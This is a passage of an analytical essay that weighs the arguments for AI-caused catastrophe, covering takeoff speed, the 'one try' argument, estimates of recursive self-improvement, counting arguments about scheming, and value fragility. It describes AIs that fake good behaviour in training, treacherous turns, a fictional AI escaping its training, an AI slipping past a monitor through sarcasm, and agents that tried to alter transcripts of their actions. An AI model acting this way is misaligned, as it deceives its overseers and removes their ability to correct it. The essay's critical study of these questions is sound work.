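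Bostrom supports the expectation of a fast takeoff with a simple model. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance, meaning how hard each further gain is. An AI that works on itself contributes more effort as it gets smarter, so if recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, an early analysis of this model, Benthall (2015) lets recalcitrance rise along with intelligence. Doubling intelligence then roughly doubles the effort but also doubles the difficulty, and growth becomes linear. He thinks prediction, which is central to intelligence, behaves somewhat like this. An AI can't improve on a perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to collect better data from the world. He is right that this argument against an explosion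 isn't decisive, since the limits may lie far above human level and companies can buy more hardware. But he shows that B1 depends heavily on recalcitrance, which Bostrom's model leaves open and researchers would have to measure.

### Collier and Harms

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares need the same premise. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for Asterisk, wrote that they need it and hardly defend it. By her count, they give a fast takeoff two sentences in their book's introduction. Yet in two later chapters they argue that all current plans for making AI safe will fail because humanity gets only one shot at the real test (Y6). Collier thought this would follow only if today's AIs were so unlike a superintelligence that studying them could teach us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expected people to have more than one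 shot. She also thought the record favoured continuity, because AI had improved along fairly predictable trends and had spent plenty of time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost at once.

Collier accused Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming a fast takeoff without defending it. If she is right that their argument needs this premise, it begs the question against anyone who expects gradual progress. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She reported his reply but disagreed. Without "some radical discontinuity", she found it very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

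She also thought the book used present AI systems inconsistently. In her view, the best reason to expect extremely advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps improving, so the book can't use present systems as evidence of what is coming and then dismiss them as uninformative about safety. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because AI might keep becoming more capable for years after the methods for controlling it had stopped working.

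Harms defends Yudkowsky's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely but says the argument doesn't need one. In his view, the book's claims about AIs' goals and why power would be useful to them (Y1 to Y4) hold however slowly AIs improve. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their fictional takeover to make this point, since its AI, Sable, can't improve itself much until it has beaten humanity. They also allow that thousands of AIs might take over together, so their argument doesn't need a single AI with a decisive lead.

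Harms also argued that continuous progress can be fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, extends existing trends without a break and still arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. Collier's review had treated speed, which is how long AI takes to get from one level to another, as nearly the same thing as discontinuity, which is how much each AI differs from the one before it.

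Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and relevant experience, so their earlier work isn't wasted. But they get only one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible, whether or not the asteroid resembles earlier ones. He thinks present safety research is likewise relevant but insufficient. He sees some truth in the hope that developers could practise on weaker AIs, as video game players fight easy enemies before the hardest one, but practice on easier problems doesn't give them a second attempt at the hard one.

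The asteroid example shows that people can have only one attempt and still learn a lot beforehand, but not that the attempt will probably fail. Engineers who had already deflected fifty slightly smaller asteroids would have good reason to be confident about the next one.

Collier replied that she had chosen the most extreme wording and now agreed that it was inaccurate. She still held that the book's case requires a radical discontinuity between the first AI that could take over and the systems before it, even if that isn't an intelligence explosion. Her main reason was that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current techniques *must* fail. She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of failure was unacceptably high. She thought gradual progress gave people a fairly strong reason to hope that they might be fine, though no guarantee. She also objected that Harms had assumed the AI's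 ability to take over by definition.

The two sides disagreed about whether Sable's story contains a jump. Engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get round its training and escape. Collier saw this as a completely new ability and desire. One of her critics answered that models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and that Sable is merely the first one clever enough to make a plan work. Even a story of continuous progress has to include a first plan that works. Collier asked why, in that case, the lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable.

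Another suggestion in Clara Collier's discussion with her critics partly answers her, which is that a safeguard can stop working without a large jump in an AI's ability. If a humourless overseer monitors the thoughts of an earnest AI and the AI becomes sarcastic, its words may look the same while their meaning changes, and the overseer won't notice. This is a reason to think a small change could matter a great deal, but someone would still have to show that such changes are common and that developers wouldn't catch them in time.

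Collier's objection weakens the book's title more than it weakens the default claim. One can expect a catastrophe and still think people have a fair chance of learning quickly enough to avoid it. Harms, who says he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, claims only that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is relatively slow.

### A changed world

Collier said in her reply that a review by Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had helped her see a related problem. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he says Yudkowsky and Soares often drop those conditions, and the world may be very different by the time anybody builds a superintelligence, which may be decades from now. People may have lived with quite powerful AIs for a long time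 by then, and researchers may be used to seeing them do unintended things with noticeably bad results.

To drop the qualification, a defender has to show either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like ours or that the changes before it arrives won't improve our chances. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky and Soares believed the second and complained that they say almost nothing to support it. He disagrees with it because he thinks the years before superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

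A takeoff that began soon and went quickly would support the claim that the world won't have changed much. Harms says the argument doesn't require a view about speed, but someone without one has to defend the claim that the changes won't help. Giving reasons for that claim would avoid circularity. Without them, the step from "with today's techniques" to "ever" equivocates between the qualified claim and the unqualified one.

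### One try

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the passage where Yudkowsky and Soares set out the one-try argument. Before a certain point, they argue, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After that point, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

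Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building successive versions and correcting the faults. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent than the last, their descendants would eventually be able to defeat unenhanced humans easily. They argue that people would still have more than one try at making this safe, because they could watch for problems at every stage.

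AIs will also pass through a range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft is in that range now, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs that can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and expect people to learn from them. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a grand solution. OpenAI released the models, saw what went wrong and patched it.

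Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated something like this in the book's online material, where they compare AIs to unfriendly dragons that people are trying to enslave. It wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once they were fully grown they would look at each other, nod, "and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so we have no idea whether slower growth would make them easier to tame. A worse problem is that the dragons are unfriendly from the start, so the analogy illustrates only that slow growth doesn't help if the hostility stays. It begs the question against people who think gradual progress would give us time to make AIs friendly, because it assumes that it wouldn't.

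But the examples on the other side aren't much better as evidence. After a plane crash, investigators are still alive to find out what happened. Microsoft is made up of people, who need food and air like everyone else and sometimes talk to journalists, and it doesn't become far more capable every few months. All the AIs from GPT-1 to GPT-5 were too weak to resist correction much, so we can't infer from their improvement that patching will still work on AIs that are strong enough to resist.

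In one sense, people get only one try no matter how slow progress is. Some AI will be the first that could take over if it tried, and nobody will have tested a safety method on such an AI. But if progress is gradual, that AI will be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, and developers will already have faced a test nearly as hard with the predecessor.

This depends on how much developers learn from each generation of AI, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that each new generation has a 10 per cent chance of defeating the methods that kept the last one safe. Developers can repair a failure until AIs are able to take over, after which any failure is fatal. If people build ten more generations after that point and the chance stays at 10 per cent each time, they survive all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If they learn enough from each generation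 to halve the chance of failure in the next (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the probability is about 81 per cent.

Progress is equally gradual in both cases, so gradual progress doesn't make people safe unless they learn from it. The example also suggests that "one try" is slightly misleading, since people might have to succeed many times in a row. The example leaves out the possibility that trustworthy AIs from one generation would help guard against the next. Takeoff speed isn't part of the calculation, but it affects how much people can learn between generations.

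Doom is nearly certain only if methods that worked on one AI would almost always fail on a slightly more capable AI that can take over. A large jump in ability could explain this, and so could Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI's behaviour could change suddenly while its abilities grew smoothly. Harms considers a similar possibility, that weaker AIs won't think about taking over because it isn't yet useful to them. He calls this a hard question and says his case doesn't depend on it.

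A defender of the default who appeals to a treacherous turn doesn't need a fast takeoff, but does need other assumptions. The AIs just below the threshold must already have the wrong goals, or be about to acquire them. They must also be able to hide this from people who are looking for it, perhaps with the help of other AIs. Barnett and colleagues have to assume nearly the opposite: that AIs in the middle range will misbehave in ways people can see and survive, that fixing the visible faults also fixes the goals behind them, and that companies will stop for long enough to do it. Harms doubts the last assumption. He says developers already notice a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most of them change course.

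### How fast is AI improving?

In 2025 Collier could fairly say that nobody should take a fast takeoff for granted. Researchers now have more evidence, because AI companies use their own systems to do AI research. In September 2026 two groups asked whether this could set off a runaway acceleration.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, wanted to know when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computers. In their model, this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

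- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1.
- The response of AI capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on the scale they use.
- The response of research effort to more capable AI is the number that nobody has measured well.

The third number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

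Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent would make engineers about four times as productive, which is the gain Anthropic's own staff reported in 2026. Their figure is very likely too high, so the feedback loop doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

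The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort has probably grown faster recently than they assume, which would raise the threshold.

They also explain how an acceleration could stall. If training an AI requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing, the total only falls by about half. Or AIs might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but slowly at anything that needs messy data from the physical world. Such a narrow acceleration would be less help to an AI that needed biology or manufacturing to take over.

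Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think it is probably getting close. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. If AIs did all AI research, they argue, each advance would enlarge the automated workforce, but the next advance would be harder to find. If the returns to research are greater than 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for this difficulty and progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than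 today within about a year and a half.

Several things might hinder a fast takeoff. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and the training run for a leading model can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) concludes that such delays matter because capability can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that.

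The most recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check much of this. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and it would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

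Forecasters drew different conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. He had little data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be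 right about what they measured.

None of these estimates assumes that AI will be dangerous, so a defender who cites them gives a doubter an independent reason to take a fast takeoff seriously, which the book's two sentences did not. But the estimates don't establish that a fast takeoff is coming, or settle the argument between Collier and Harms. Progress at twice the old pace isn't a discontinuity. Even in a full intelligence explosion, AIs might pass through every intermediate stage that Barnett and colleagues expect, but spend weeks at each stage instead of years, which would leave people little time to learn from any of them.

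Chan and colleagues add that people might lose the ability, as well as the time, to learn from these stages. Once AIs do most of the research, people may no longer have the expertise to notice problems, and a misaligned AI could corrupt the development of its successors. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. People survived that failure and studied it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but records that AIs can alter are harder to learn from. But AIs could also speed up safety research, and Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effect would be larger.

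If the takeoff is slow, Bostrom's scenario, in which one AI with a decisive lead causes a catastrophe, becomes much less likely. Many AIs could still take over together, or people could hand over control bit by bit. But a defender of the default claim would then need another explanation for why people would fail to correct the AIs' goals in the years available.

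## Does the argument assume that AI would be indifferent to people?

How much AIs' goals will need correcting depends on what those goals are to begin with. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and "don't care about you at all". Many sceptics would accept that conditional claim but want to know why the AIs wouldn't care.

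People who try to answer often run three claims together:

- Orthogonality: an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.
- The majority claim: most possible goals give no weight to human welfare.
- The training claim: the goals that AIs actually get from training will give human welfare no weight, or too little to affect what the AIs do.

The default claim needs the training claim, which doesn't follow from orthogonality and the majority claim together. A keyboard can produce any sequence of letters, and nearly all possible sequences are gibberish, but nobody expects a newspaper to be gibberish, because journalists chose the letters. Gibberish would be a good guess if the letters had been typed at random. A defender of the training claim therefore has to say something about how training selects among possible goals.

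### Counting goals

The quickest argument that an AI would be indifferent to people is a counting argument. Far more possible goals leave people out than include them, so unless training strongly favours goals that include people, an AI will probably end up with one that leaves them out.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on "scheming" contains a careful version of the argument. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to behave until people trust it, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. So there are "more" schemers that score well, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers to argue more loosely that an AI could become a schemer in lots of ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains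 why training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't especially principled.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in their 2024 essay for the blog AI Optimists, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and a network could in principle give any of 19,999 answers to each. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the pairs. The number of ways to fill in the remaining answers has about 430 million digits, and hardly any of those ways gets even half of the new sums right. Anyone who predicted by counting would expect the network to memorise its 992 answers and fail at everything else, but networks trained like this do learn to solve sums they haven't seen.

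Networks can fail in the predicted way. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded some networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but still ended at one that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. So training can be unlikely to produce bad solutions even when they far outnumber good ones.

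Belrose and Pope think both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. In other cases, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities we list are that an AI schemes and that it doesn't, the rule gives scheming a probability of 50 per cent.

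*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference, and you draw a random straight line from one side of the circle to the other. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats all its possibilities alike, so "a random line" is ambiguous unless you specify the method, and so is "a random goal".

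Some defenders replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, since training searches among these. Simple patterns of behaviour correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do. As a crude model, suppose a program has 1,000 binary digits. If the rule for addition takes 200 of them, the other 800 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰⁰ programs add correctly. If memorising the training answers takes 900, only 2¹⁰⁰ programs do that, whatever they do with new sums. Adders outnumber memorisers by a factor of 2⁷⁰⁰, so counting this way gives the right prediction, that a network will learn to add rather than memorise.

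One commenter then counted goals the same way. Specifying "help people" takes many digits, while specifying a program that pursues whatever goal its leftover digits encode takes very few. Nearly every goal such a program could end up with would be bad, but it would still score well if it was clever enough to see that it should behave during training. This count favours bad goals without implying that networks can't learn to add.

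But it assumes an AI that can already plan, knows that people are training it, and is willing to deceive them for a distant goal. The commenter agreed that counting would be negligible evidence if AIs like that were unlikely for other reasons. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though he thought this might matter very little.

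In the 2026 discussion, a defender of counting said that under most ways of measuring the space of goals, friendly goals will be a tiny fraction of it unless one builds in some very specific information. The author replied that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs without much trouble. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that just as reliably produces AIs that don't kill us. The defender still thought that counting is informative, but agreed that nearly all the work is finding out how training changes the odds. Training also supplies very specific information, since companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers.

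So even if the majority claim is true, we may learn little from it about trained AIs. The power-seeking theorems have the same limitation, because they treat all shuffles of an AI's rewards alike. A defender who offers only the count assumes that training doesn't favour goals that include people, and so begs the question against anyone who thinks it does.

### What evolution got

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument, because theirs is about training. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, part of their book's online resources, they imagine training an AI to paint your barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth movements of its arm, or your approving looks, or bright colours, and most likely a whole collection of such things. All of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in an AI with much more intelligence and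 many more options.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence that this happens. Natural selection "trained" people only to pass on their genes, but most people ignored the chance to have hundreds of offspring through sperm and egg banks. They also ran an informal online poll about a being who offers, for 1 dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children, which they reckon is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. About 49 per cent of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. The being was "shady", and Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, but it does suggest that people don't simply want what evolution selected them for.

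In the book they add that an AI with strange purposes wouldn't happen to fill the future with flourishing people, any more than we happen to build our dwellings with a prime number of stones. We have nothing against prime numbers, but we never check. This illustrates indifference well, but it doesn't support the claim about training, because nobody has spent years rewarding us for getting the number of stones right, while AI companies do reward their models for treating people well. The comparison works as an argument only if we already believe that these rewards don't make AIs care.

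Barnett and colleagues object to the evolution analogy. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing of what the brain learns during its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. In their view, that makes it more like a person's learning than like evolution, and a person's upbringing predicts their values fairly well. Someone raised in a culture where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

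They are right that gradient descent has much finer control, but it adjusts the network only to improve its output on training examples. If an AI that wants to help you and an AI that wants your approval give the same answers throughout training, nothing in those answers favours one over the other. The child in their example already has a human brain, which evolved among people who had to learn each other's customs, and that may be part of why upbringing works so well.

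Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out a more important difference between natural selection and AI training. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean from human writing before developers start to shape its conduct, so its goals can use those concepts. An AI can know what honesty is without caring about it, but it is more likely to end up caring about honesty if it has the concept.

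Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has proposed selective breeding as a closer comparison than natural selection. If careful people kept breeding creatures for both friendliness and intelligence, and watched the results, he thinks this might keep working until the creatures were far beyond present human abilities. Unlike natural selection, selective breeding involves people who can notice when they are getting the wrong thing. They could still miss a creature clever enough to fake friendliness.

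A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), which came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, offers evidence for both sides. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin. So an AI can learn the wrong goal while behaving perfectly in training, and a little variety in the training may be enough to fix it. But the researchers knew what to vary, and their agent was far too simple to have been hiding anything.

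Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI has a precise inner goal that training could get wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection couldn't determine whether frogs aim at flies or at little black dots, because a frog in a pond eats equally well either way. Belrose and Pope reply that frogs have no goal that exact. Evolution only had to produce frogs that snapped at the right things in the situations they were likely to meet, and training likewise only has to produce AIs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a fair point about frogs in ponds, but a frog in a laboratory full of black pellets would go hungry. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a superintelligence would also face, and create, situations very unlike its training.

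### The colleague with the biscuits

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the majority claim to explain why the friendliness of today's chatbots doesn't reassure them. Many possible goals could lead an AI to act friendly, they say, and most of those goals would turn out badly if the AI pursued them as hard as it could. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. If a coworker brings home-made biscuits to the office, she may be generous or planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible reasons for sharing biscuits aren't generous. But we rightly dismiss the idea of a poisoning plot unless we have specific evidence for it.

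This shows that "most possible goals" proves too much, but not that we can dismiss the same worry about AIs. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about what leads people to bring biscuits to work, and those people have very rarely turned out to be poisoners. Nobody has that sort of experience with superintelligences. If an unidentified stranger had left the biscuits, most of us would hesitate without needing to count possible motives. In both cases, we need to know where the motives come from.

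In a 2020 interview, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, pointed out a related weakness in the older arguments. They treat making an AI capable and giving it goals as separate jobs, as though developers might build a superintelligence first and choose its goals afterwards. In machine learning, developers do both together. A cleaning robot that throws out your passport with the rubbish is not yet a capable cleaner, and its makers will have to teach it what people want to keep before they can sell it.

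Belrose and Pope give a technical reason to expect the same thing. Some accounts of scheming describe a general system for achieving goals, into which any goal could be inserted. Such a system would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needed it. Training a network as a whole for its actual tasks usually works better, so an AI's abilities and goals will tend to be intertwined. Orthogonality remains true as a claim about what is possible, but the picture of AI that made it seem relevant to prediction looks much less natural.

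The incentive Garfinkel describes leads developers to get goals right only as far as customers can tell the difference. The cleaning robot's owner finds out about the passport within days, but other faults can take longer to notice. AI Impacts, which sets out the case for AI risk before criticising it, gives the example of an AI whose only aim is to maximize a company's revenue. It could earn the company a great deal of money for a while, and do obvious harm only after it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue by other means.

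### How close is close enough?

Training might give AIs something like human values, with some errors, but defenders have an older argument that this wouldn't be good enough. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky claimed that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI that lacked just one part of it might produce a future worth almost nothing to us. For example, an AI that shared all our values except variety might find the best possible moment and repeat it forever.

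Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts list of counterarguments that deleting a whole component isn't a small error. Human faces are also "fragile" in this sense, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a face, but AIs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory makes that kind of mistake, and so might a programmer writing down human values from memory, which is closer to what people had in mind in 2009. Grace suggests that an AI that learned our values as well as image generators have learned faces might act on them better than we do.

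Grace adds that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how they thought things through. If an AI's values fell somewhere within that range, a future it controlled might be no worse for you than one controlled by other people. So anyone arguing that catastrophe is the default has to show that developers can't get an AI's goals close enough, not just that they can't get them exactly right, and nobody knows how close is close enough. She makes one large exception. If training accidentally produced an AI that understood its situation and only pretended to have the values its developers wanted, its real values could be almost anything.

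She also says she can't describe a utility function that an AI might plausibly learn and that would be disastrous despite being very close to a human one. One candidate is the utility function of an AI that has 100 units of matter to divide between flourishing people and lifelike imitations that aren't conscious, and that training has left valuing a unit of imitations 1 per cent more than a unit of people. If the values add up, the AI does best by making 100 units of imitations and no people. If value instead grows with the square root of each amount, so that each further unit adds less than the one before, it does best with about 49.5 units of people and 50.5 of imitations. Whether the same small error is fatal or trivial therefore depends on how an AI's preferences trade off against each other, which the fragility argument doesn't establish.

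Carlsmith grants, at least for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong values would lead to a nearly worthless world if an AI optimized the distant future for them with extreme force. But he thinks developers should instead be trying to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI needs an aversion to certain kinds of action more than it needs to share our vision of the future. He imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty" instead of honesty, a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This would end in catastrophe only if the AI met one of those cases in practice and its odd behaviour there included trying to seize power. Programs that classify photographs recognise cats in a somewhat alien way, and can be fooled by doctored pictures that would fool no human, but they are reliable enough to use.

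Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to show that strange motives would be catastrophic. They argue in their book that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that the AI's other motives could outweigh that one, unless taking over is so easy that any benefit is enough reason to do it. He especially doubts that takeover would be that easy for the moderately superhuman AIs that will come first.

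He doesn't think this makes the plan safe. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying, and a rule strong enough to prevent that may also make the AI too timid to be useful. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. If he is right, indifference would not be enough for catastrophe, since even an AI that cared nothing for human welfare might leave people in charge because it had learned to do as they said.

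### A little sunlight

At the other extreme, people might survive an AI takeover because the AI cared about them very slightly. Christiano argued for this possibility in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagined some weak alien creatures wondering whether the humans who are about to arrive will murder them all. The humans gain nothing by murdering them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so maybe they will let the creatures carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Similarly, an AI with the resources of a galaxy could keep humanity alive with a tiny fraction of them, and almost any concern for people would be reason enough to do so.

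One could object that an AI's slight concern for people might take a form they would hate. Christiano thought this set too high a standard. The AI would only have to avoid giving people something they considered as bad as death, not work out what they would want under ideal conditions. That seems much easier with creatures who can say what they want.

Yudkowsky responded to a similar hope in a 2024 essay, arguing that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth a little sunlight just because it easily could. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for us and lose only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who had about 170 billion dollars. Arnault wouldn't send you 77 dollars, the same fraction of his wealth, just because he could afford it.

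This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would leave us alone because space is so big, but it doesn't answer Christiano, whose argument is about an AI that cares about us a little. The comparison is also unfair in one respect. Humanity would be asking the AI for only one gap in its solar panels, whereas all 8 billion of us have as good a claim to Arnault's 77 dollars as you do. Sending everyone that much would cost him more than 600 billion dollars, over three times what he has.

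The AI may lose less by giving up the sunlight than by accepting the risk of leaving people free. Suppose that leaving people alive and free gave them a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival AI that took everything away from the first one. For an AI that wanted as many resources as possible, the expected loss from that risk would be about 2,200 times the loss of the sunlight. An AI that cared very slightly about people might give up the sunlight for them but not accept the risk. It could reduce the risk by keeping people alive and making sure that they never built anything dangerous again. People would then survive but permanently lose control of their future, which is also an existential catastrophe. So Christiano's argument threatens the claim that everyone dies much more than it threatens the claim that catastrophe is the default.

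### Assumed or argued for

People can easily assume indifference without noticing, because the word can describe an AI's motives or their result. If "indifferent" means that an AI's concern for people is too weak to affect what it does, then an AI that cares enough to spare us isn't indifferent, however little it cares. Under that definition, concluding that an indifferent AI wouldn't spare us only repeats the assumption. Someone making the argument needs a reason to expect concern that weak, and the reason has to come from how people make AIs.

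Soares's remark on the podcast and Yudkowsky's line about atoms both assume that AI would be indifferent to people. They beg the question if someone offers them as the whole case for expecting catastrophe, but not if they are only meant to explain what would follow from indifference.

Bostrom argues that AI would be indifferent to people rather than assuming it. He says that developers who tried to specify good goals would end up with perverse ones, as when an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. This argument was stronger when people expected to write an AI's goals by hand. Present language models can explain why nobody wants a paralysed smile. The argument now depends on what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed.

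*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues from the way companies build AI rather than by counting possible goals. It claims that if today's methods lead directly to sufficiently powerful systems, disaster is likely by default unless developers take specific countermeasures. A sceptic can dispute what those methods produce, but doesn't have to accept as a premise that AI would be indifferent to people.

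Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI would be indifferent to people, but they make a much stronger case that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones (Y3) than that those goals will leave people out (Y4). The barn painter and the unpopular sperm banks are examples of training producing something other than what it rewarded, but they don't show that the result leaves out what was rewarded altogether. Evolution selected only for genes, yet many people who would never use a sperm bank want children and love the ones they have. An AI whose values had drifted as far from its training as ours have from reproduction might still care about people, though in its own way and less than we would like. Yudkowsky and Soares can rule that out only if value is fragile or the AI's kindness was an act from the beginning.

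## What does the behaviour of actual AI systems show?

People can investigate whether existing AIs are only pretending to be kind. The findings could support the disputed premises without circularity, because a sceptic can accept them without accepting any claim about extinction. But an observation supports a theory only if the theory made that observation more likely, and some critics say the case for doom doesn't make any observation of present AI more or less likely.

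### A theory that fits everything?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that they can't find a theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's work of how training shapes motives that also makes predictions about weaker systems. They aren't asking the pair to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues add that the pair didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave well, and have since said their theory was compatible with both.

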